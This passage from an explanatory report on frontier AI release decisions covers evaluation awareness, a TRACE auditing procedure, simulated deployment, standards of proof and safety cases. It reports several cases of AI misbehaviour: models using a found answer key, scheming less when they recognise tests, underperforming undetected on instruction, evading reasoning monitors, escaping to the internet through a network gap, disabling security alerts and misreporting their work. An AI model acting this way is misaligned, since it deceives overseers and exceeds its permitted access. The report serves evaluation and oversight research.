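| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The near-perfect detection rate shows that the model can identify a test when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It doesn't show that the model does so unprompted. The much lower rates in the second row may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found signs of recognition in a model's internal representations on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts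 from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so they only suggest that unspoken recognition is more common than spoken.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a release only if it changes behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key. A more worrying case comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, which trained models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims through covert actions. Covert actions became less frequent, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness itself, and it shows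 that at least part of the apparent improvement came from models recognising the test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also reports that awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

### The Evaluation Differential and TRACE

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly by giving the same model the same tasks in two kinds of context. The Evaluation Differential for a behaviour, such as covert action, is T − D, where T is the rate of the behaviour in contexts that look like tests and D is the rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use. To compare different behaviours, they divide the differential by the pooled standard deviation of the scores plus a small constant, which keeps the result from becoming huge when the scores hardly vary. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a single figure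 for a whole model would be meaningless.

They also prove that an evaluator cannot work out the differential from an average score. A model that behaves well in every test and badly in all ordinary use scores 50% when averaged over an equal mix of the two contexts, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. The differential for good behaviour is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second, but extra runs will not distinguish them unless the evaluator scores the two contexts separately.

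The differential, which is the rate in tests minus the rate in real use, matters most for claims that a rate is below some limit. In a hypothetical example, a developer finds scheming in 5% of tests and claims that the rate in real use is below 10%. Other evidence suggests that the differential is −20 percentage points, because models scheme less when they recognise a test. If so, the rate in real use is 5 + 20 = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result was well under the limit.

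TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation) is a procedure for deciding which claims about a model the evidence supports. An auditor first states the claim in measurable terms, specifying the behaviour, the limit, the model version and the intended use. The auditor then constructs one set of test-like contexts and one set of ordinary-looking contexts, and asks independent raters to tell them apart, which helps identify the cues that reveal a test. Next, the auditor gathers any available evidence that the model recognises tests, replays the tasks in the ordinary-looking contexts and estimates the difference in behaviour. The auditor also removes the cues one at a time to see which of them affect the result. Finally, the auditor rewrites the claim and publishes it beside the original.

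| Class | Kind of claim | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model did this in the test, or the test is known to be harsher than real use | The claim stands, for the test conditions or as a one-sided limit |
| Degraded | The model does this at a certain rate in use | The result narrows the plausible range but doesn't give the rate |
| Inverted | The rate in use is within a safe limit, but the differential puts it outside | The developer withdraws the claim for real use |
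| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | The auditor treats it as weakened and states what evidence would settle it |

A failed test is good evidence that a model can fail in that way, but the evidence from a passed test is much easier to undermine.

Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE to public reports of past incidents and took no new measurements. The reports were too incomplete for a full audit. They classed the BrowseComp score as stable evidence of what the model did but degraded evidence of its success rate in use. For the destructive-coding test, they had signs of recognition but no comparison of behaviour, so they called the claim a candidate for inversion. The scheming study came closest to what TRACE requires, but it had no replay in ordinary use and no stated limit to check the result against.

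The hardest part of an audit is constructing contexts that look ordinary. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer choosing these contexts alone could pick favorable ones, and they want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice. A company that knew which cues an auditor looks for could also train its model on those cues. There may be no ordinary context for comparison when a test covers something that never happens outside tests.

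### When real behaviour is better than tested behaviour

Knowing that it is being tested can make a model behave worse. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI reports that models with high rates of metagaming heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Its experiments suggest that the difference is partly explained by what the model thinks the test is for. A model might, for instance, take a warning to be an obstacle that the testers want it to overcome, though OpenAI gives no such example.

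The finding means that a developer cannot assume which way awareness distorts a result, and has to measure the direction for each behaviour. Models that did better in the test tended to do better in production, so an imperfect test could still help rank them. But the finding doesn't justify assuming that models generally behave worse in tests than in production. It concerns whether models heed a visible warning, and the scheming study found the opposite effect when it measured whether they refrain from covert action. OpenAI also gives no rates and doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell how large the gap was.

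### Simulated deployment

Before release, a developer has no data on real use of the new model to compare with its test results. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI approximate that use with conversations from the previous model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count instances of known kinds. After release, the same graders count those instances in real traffic, so the developer can check its pre-release forecast.

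The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it in 7. The simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate did change.

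The worst forecasting error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They may be able to fix this problem, but a larger sample would not have fixed it. The 3/n formula would not have helped either, because it accounts for chance but not for differences between the simulation and real use.

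Tools make the simulation harder because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. Without extra help, its output fooled a model-based judge 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell real work from simulated work.

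The method cannot rule out very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a new ability. The main study also left out business customers, files and coding agents, where mistakes might do some of the most damage.

### Fixed tests, real use and deliberate searches

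OpenAI combines three sources of evidence about alignment: fixed tests, observation of training and real use, and searches by AI agents that it calls auditors. Fixed tests let the company compare successive models on known problems, such as bypassing restrictions or hiding obstacles from users, but they miss failures that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole task histories and then restored limited access.

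Observing real use can reveal such surprises. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied this to monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. But observation covers only the tasks that users bring and the failures that monitors can detect. Staff at an AI company also use a model differently from how customers do, and a safeguard that blocks an action hides what the model would have done next. Logs also help only if somebody reads them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic found them in a retrospective review that it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

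Auditor agents look for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary traffic or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI gives them a lot of computing power to alter a task, watch the response and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The UK's AI Security Institute looks for one particular danger in a similar way. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of models at work inside AI companies. This kind of search cannot measure how often a failure occurs, because the auditor steers towards it. If the search finds nothing, the auditor may not have been good enough. OpenAI turns some of the auditors' discoveries into fixed tests that it can run on every later model.

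Developers must combine these partial results into a judgement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training that these models received, and an alignment assessment. Individually, two of these support only "somewhat unlikely" and the other two "unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could undermine both the alignment assessment and whatever Anthropic learned from testing earlier models, and the company acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

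## How strong the evidence must be

A developer that considers severe misalignment "very unlikely" still has to decide whether that is unlikely enough to release the model. It needs a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence for a claim must be before anyone acts on it. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually needs only to find a claim more likely true than false. The burden of proof is separate, and falls on the side that loses if the evidence doesn't meet the standard. In a criminal trial that side is the prosecution, so the defendant is acquitted if the evidence falls short.

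Two people can agree that developers should have to prove their models safe and still disagree about a release, because one would accept a 5% chance of error and the other only 0.1%.

### Four rules for release

| Rule | Who has to produce the evidence | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless someone shows danger | Whoever objects to the release | The developer releases the model |
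| Release only if the developer shows safety | The developer | The developer withholds the model |
| Strengthen safeguards unless the developer can rule out danger | The developer, if it wants to avoid the safeguards | The developer adds the safeguards and releases the model |
| Release if the model adds little to the risk from existing models | Depends on how the rule is written | Depends on who has to prove the comparison |

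Developers can release most software unless someone has shown that it is dangerous. The best argument for applying the same rule to AI models is that delay also does harm. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged that limits on Astra's cybersecurity functions would prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Another argument is that nobody can prove a model will never cause harm. But under this rule, the first convincing evidence of danger may be a disaster. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older industries built their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some possible harms from AI would be irreversible or global. The rule also rewards developers for weak testing, which rarely finds danger.

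The case for requiring developers to show that their models are safe is that they have the model, choose the tests and earn the revenue, while strangers bear much of the harm. In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to impose a version of this rule through an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties have approved its guardrails, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry. But nobody yet knows how to prove a frontier model safe. OpenAI itself doubts that it can make its arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Applied literally, the rule would block harmless models along with dangerous ones, so it needs to specify how much risk counts as safe.

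A developer that can't rule out danger may still be able to release the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed this approach in August, when it tightened its controls on Astra before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical level. It makes sense to err towards caution because an unnecessary safeguard wastes some users' time, while a missing one could allow a catastrophe. The objection is that testers can never rule out danger completely, so as models improve, every release will get the safeguards and the capability test will no longer affect the decision. The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which may be harder than showing that the model is weak.

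The argument for considering only added risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic partly relied on this argument when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5, which was already on general release. But small additions accumulate: if ten successive models each add 10% to the risk, the last poses about 2.6 times the original risk, though no single release looked important. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For its High level in biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so the comparison doesn't become more lenient as newer models come out.

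### What a clean test result leaves

To apply any of these rules, a developer has to turn a test result into a probability that the model is dangerous. Suppose experts give a new model a 10% chance of having crossed a capability threshold, and the model then passes a test that detects 80% of models that have crossed it and wrongly flags 5% of those that haven't.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. A hundred have crossed the threshold, and the test misses 20 of them. Of the 900 that haven't crossed, 855 pass. Altogether 875 models pass and 20 of these are over the threshold, so the remaining chance is 20/875, or 2.3%. In general, with a prior probability π, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the chance after a clean result is

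π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose poor elicitation cuts the detection rate to 40%. The test then misses 60 of the hundred dangerous models, 915 models pass in total, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 60/915, or 6.6%. The developer would report the same clean result in both cases, but the chance that the model is dangerous is nearly three times as high in the second.

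The prior matters even more. If the previous model had come close to the threshold, experts might start from 50%, and a clean result on the better test would still leave about a 17% chance that the new model has crossed it. An alarm isn't conclusive either. With the 10% prior, 45 of the better test's 125 alarms are false, so a model that sets one off has a 64% chance of having crossed the threshold.

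A second clean test with the same error rates would reduce the 2.3% to about 0.5% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But if both tests miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise tests and underperform on purpose, the second result adds almost no evidence. A developer therefore learns more from a different kind of test than from another of the same kind.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely. To measure a detection rate, testers need models they know to be over the threshold, and they may have none. The prior is a judgement by experts, whose forecasts for the laboratory trial were well off. OpenAI makes some allowance for this uncertainty by treating any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in use. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, the company's options include using a conservative upper bound instead of the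 observed score.

### How much risk is acceptable

Whether 2.3% is low enough depends on what happens if the developer is wrong and what people gain if it is right. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, q the chance that releasing such a model causes a severe harm that would not otherwise occur, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit of releasing now instead of waiting. On a simple comparison of expected harm and benefit, release is worthwhile if B is greater than p × q × H, that is, if p is less than B/(qH).

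OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If H is $200 billion and q is, purely for illustration, 1%, the expected harm is about $46 million after a clean result on the better test and about $131 million after a clean result on the test with poor elicitation. If releasing now is worth $100 million, a clean result justifies release only if it leaves less than a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, which only the better test does.

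If q is 10% instead, the line falls to 0.5% and neither result is good enough. If q stays at 1% but the release is worth $500 million, the line rises to 25%. That is above the experts' starting estimate of 10%, so the developer could justify release without running the test.

The same arithmetic supports strengthening safeguards even after a clean result. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million in delays and lost work and remove 90% of the expected harm. After a clean result on the better test, they would still prevent about $41 million in expected harm, more than they cost. They stop being worthwhile only when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold falls below about 0.6%, so "ruling out danger" here means showing that the chance is below that level.

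Putting a price on deaths is contentious, and many people would reject a gamble with thousands of lives however large the expected benefit. The calculation also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A company that counts all its revenue but only the damages it expects to pay will accept more risk than the public would. It may also count the model's whole value as the benefit, when the relevant benefit is only what people lose by waiting. Limiting the risk of each release doesn't limit the total risk. Twenty releases that each carry an independent 0.1% chance of severe harm together carry about a 2% chance.

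For these reasons it helps to choose the limit before seeing the results. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its safety goals (for example, that no single failure should cause loss of life) and its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. It later compares its findings with those criteria.

### The companies' own rules

AI companies have mostly not set such limits. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers assessed written commitments, not conduct, and used a scheme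 that one of them helped develop, so a low score doesn't show that a company is careless. Still, outsiders can't tell when a company loosens a risk tolerance it has never stated.

OpenAI's framework is typical in giving figures for the size of a severe harm but no maximum probability. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In either case, OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group has to be confident that the safeguards do this before it recommends deployment. For each deployment, staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. These levels are the closest thing to a numerical standard, but the framework doesn't specify them in advance.

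This vagueness has a reasonable defence. If experts' estimates of p and q could each be wrong by a factor of ten, a precise limit might give a false impression of rigour, and staff might adjust their estimates to meet it. But a company could still publish a rough range and explain its uncertainty. Readers could then see whether the range moved when a valuable model was ready for release.

A separate provision lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions put the burden of justifying the change on OpenAI. The provision is partly reasonable,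 because strict limits on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. But the requirement to be more protective than the rival is easier to meet when the rival's safeguards get worse. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

The wording of these rules has legal consequences in California, where a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as one. OpenAI also has more than one framework to follow. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1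 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (October 27, 2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's practice has changed faster than its published framework. On November 18, OpenAI said that a model now needs a safety review before internal deployment and another before external deployment. At each stage, the company asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment. Once the model has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

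The standard of proof for alignment can reasonably be lower during research if isolation limits the possible harm, but then the evidence for the isolation has to be strong. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, reports that on September 20 a model in training exploited a gap in network settings and got limited internet access, and that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems. It is less clear how independent the reviews are, since OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

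### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Within a month, OpenAI released a model it considered capable of Critical cyber harm and withheld that model's successor, which it considered less well behaved.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to judge both whether the model had reached the Critical level and whether its safeguards were good enough. The evidence that it had reached that level was strong. While attacking recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. The experts' tests against a hardened browser and operating system supported the same conclusion. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described only a few in its announcement. This matters little, because a mistaken Critical rating would only have led to more caution.

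A mistake about the safeguards could do far more damage, so the evidence for them needed to be stronger. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers, monitoring of high-risk accounts and limits on who gets the advanced functions. The argument for release depends heavily on these other layers, but OpenAI gave no comparable success rate for them in the announcement.

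The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was mostly favourable. It never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked its action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. But this comparison shows only that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, and a more capable model may do more damage each time it misbehaves. If the average damage per failure more than doubles, expected harm rises even when the number of failures is halved.

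Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could underperform in evaluations undetected when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI answered that these results came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. That is a fair reason to expect few problems in ordinary use, but a weaker reason to trust the monitors if a later model has hidden aims of its own.

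OpenAI published far less about GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, which thezvi quotes. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on "scope authorization", pressing ahead without asking permission and sometimes using external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

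Jain's account includes no test scores, sample sizes or pass marks. OpenAI issues a system card when it releases a model, so a model that it withholds may never get one. Outsiders therefore have much more evidence about the release than about the decision not to release, and can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both decisions. It is also unclear how much safety drove the decision to withhold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations could be true, because a coding agent that misreports its work is both unsafe and bad for users.

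Both decisions still fit the cost-benefit rule. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so customers would lose relatively little by waiting for the next version. OpenAI also planned to train future models from the same base, so some of its work would still be useful. When the benefit of a release is small, even moderate evidence of a problem can justify withholding the model.

Later releases make the bar harder to identify. GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reached the Critical level, went on sale in October with the protections built for Astra. Help Net Security reported OpenAI's claim that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to disclose obstacles honestly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles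 when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI released it anyway, and said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, may have been much more dishonest, or the new safeguards may have made the difference, but readers can't tell which without comparable scores for the withheld model.

### The proposals of November 2026

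In late November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for common rules. In a November 22 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

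This would put the burden of proof on developers during development as well as at release. OpenAI's main argument is that a shared rule would let a cautious company wait without losing ground to a less cautious one. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, and it said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A shared rule would also give companies less reason to relax their safeguards because a rival had.

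OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model assigns probability pᵢ to the token that comes next at each of N positions, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. One attraction is that perplexity reflects general ability, so it might give warning of dangers that nobody has written a test for.

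Perplexity also has serious weaknesses. It depends on the text used and on how the model divides that text into tokens. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, cites TechCrunch's report that Pachocki himself considers values hard to compare between laboratories. He also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning a cyberattack while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, but the values come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. These problems are a good reason to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, as OpenAI proposes, though developers would then have to agree on those too.

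For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test of sufficient safeguards to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people and monitoring systems can detect what a model is doing. Its reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. For example, OpenAI found Astra less monitorable than Sol but still released it. Whether a model like Astra would pass the proposed test depends on where the threshold lies and how much monitorability is enough, and OpenAI specifies neither in its statement. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will always require some judgement.

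OpenAI also does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, as Infocom points out. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic had already delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work first. A law like the one Amodei proposed could let someone other than the developer find the evidence insufficient. Lawmakers or regulators would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which most companies have so far avoided stating.

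## Safety cases: setting out the argument for release

Once someone has decided how much risk is acceptable, a developer still has to show that its model stays within that limit. A list of test results doesn't show this, because it leaves out the reasoning that connects the results to the risk. For example, a reader can't work out how likely a serious attack is from Astra's refusal rate and monitoring results alone.

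*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument. The developer starts from the conclusion it wants others to accept and works down to the evidence, stating each step. A critic can then reject the conclusion by pointing to the step that fails, whereas a critic given only a list of results first has to guess what the argument was.

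Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Most cases also contain assumptions, which the developer relies on without proving. A defeater is a reason that would undermine a step in the case.

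Suppose a developer cites the laboratory trial with novices to support the claim that its model does not greatly help untrained people produce a virus. The evidence is that participants with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without. The argument is that a very helpful model would have given the AI group a clear lead. The developer assumes that participants used the models about as well as a real attacker would, and that its own model is no more capable than those in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues reported better advice from newer models, which is a defeater for the second assumption.

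Some defeaters contradict the claim, as when someone shows a model doing what it supposedly can't do. Others discredit the evidence, as Astra's misconfigured HealthBench run did. A defeater can also break the link between sound evidence and the claim, as evaluation awareness does when a model behaves well only in tests. A developer should look for defeaters before it relies on the case and record its answer to each.

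"The model is safe" is too vague to test, so the developer has to narrow the claim and then split it. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment and specifying the conditions in which the system will operate, according to *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026). They usually consider harm from intended use, not from attacks, but the developer of a frontier model has to consider attacks too. Its top claim might be that if it offers the model through its own servers, to hostile customers as well as honest ones, the expected harm from cyberattacks will stay below a stated level. It can split this claim by route to harm, and then split each route into claims about what the model can do, how well the safeguards hold and how quickly the company would respond to a failure. It stops when a test or a document can settle each remaining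 claim.

The smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one, and the more of them there are, the harder it is to be sure that all are true. If a top claim depends on ten smaller claims, each 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten 0.5% chances of error add up to 5%, so a developer that wants to be 95% sure of the top claim, whether or not the errors are independent, could aim to be 99.5% sure of each smaller one, though few claims about frontier models are that certain.

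### A worked case: safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer. The developer's AI assistant could give novices meaningful help in causing large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The argument relies instead on refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and daily repairs.

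The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase the risk of a given class of harm above a threshold. The threshold is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. The main claims beneath it are these, with some possible defeaters added:

| Claim | Support | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests | Skilled attackers also gain, or there is a second route |
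| Tests do not overstate how well the safeguards hold | A skilled, well-paid test team and a representative set of harmful requests | Real attackers do better than the test team |
| The risk calculation does not understate the danger | Experts' judgement of its inputs and assumptions | An input is wrong by more than the safety margin |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Written policies | Nobody notices the danger, or the company hesitates |
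| The safeguards stay in place | Written policies, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them | The company loosens a safeguard after complaints |

The developer tests the safeguards by hiring a red team to try to get past them. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). Each team member's results form a curve relating time spent trying to get past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves.

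These curves measure effort, and a risk model turns effort into expected harm. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), and how long people are willing to keep trying. An attempt means more than two weeks' work by a novice with less than $30,000. The experts also estimate the chance of success after time t without the assistant, p₀(t), and use capability tests to estimate the chance with an unprotected assistant, p₁(t). If p₂(t) is the chance with safeguards in place and f(t) is the distribution of time invested, the added risk per year is

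aD ∫ [p₂(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt.

The red team's results provide p₂. Suppose an attacker needs time w to make a certain number of requests to an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add time e. The attacker then needs w + e to reach the same chance of success, so p₂(w + e) = p₁(w).

Consider an example with invented numbers. Ten novices a year each spend six months on an attempt, and each success causes $1 billion in damage. Without AI, each novice has a 0.8% chance of success. With the unprotected assistant, the chance is 1% after three months of work and 4% after six. Releasing it without safeguards would therefore add 3.2 percentage points per attempt, or $320 million a year in expected damage. Suppose the red team finds that getting past the safeguards takes as long as the work itself. Six months of effort then produces only three months of progress, so the chance of success is 1% and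 the added expected damage is $20 million a year.

If the safeguards add only half as much time, six months of effort produces four months of progress. The chance of success is then 1.8% and the added damage is $100 million. The measured delay was off by a factor of two, but the added risk is five times as large, which would turn a pass into a failure if the threshold were $50 million.

The developer in the example keeps testing after launch, because more people can then look for weaknesses, and commits to acting within a month if the forecast risk approaches the threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which all the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to make progress, so a one-month response is fast enough. The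 developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that an attacker could cause within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

The most important assumption is that the red team gets past the safeguards at least as quickly as real attackers would. The estimated delay depends on this, and so does the response, since the month starts only when the developer learns of a weakness. If attackers find one and keep it secret, the month may never start. Clymer and colleagues want the team to have at least a novice's resources and information, and its members to have proven skills, large rewards for success and no shares in the company. These are good reasons to expect a strong team, but they don't measure how it compares with the attackers.

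Two smaller steps can also be challenged. In the test, the developer repairs weaknesses after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, but in real use it would repair them only every 24 hours. The test is therefore fair only if the experts are right that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. The case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, partly because models in 2024 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That evidence is weaker now, because Astra can underperform undetected when OpenAI instructs it to. Clymer and colleagues' other reason, that a model is unlikely to have hidden aims that helping novices would serve, is still somewhat persuasive.

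### Reusable patterns of argument

Developers can structure a safety case using the classification by Lee and colleagues, which has three types of claim (about assertions, constraints and capabilities), five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The evidence ranges from experiments and field data to formal proofs and expert opinion, and a single case can combine several kinds. The misuse example includes experimental results from the red team, a simulation and a comparison with a world without the assistant, but expert judgement supports more of its steps than any other kind of evidence.

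Lee and colleagues also propose four patterns, reusable pieces of argument for recurring problems. One is for systems that change, which raises questions about keeping a safety case up to date.

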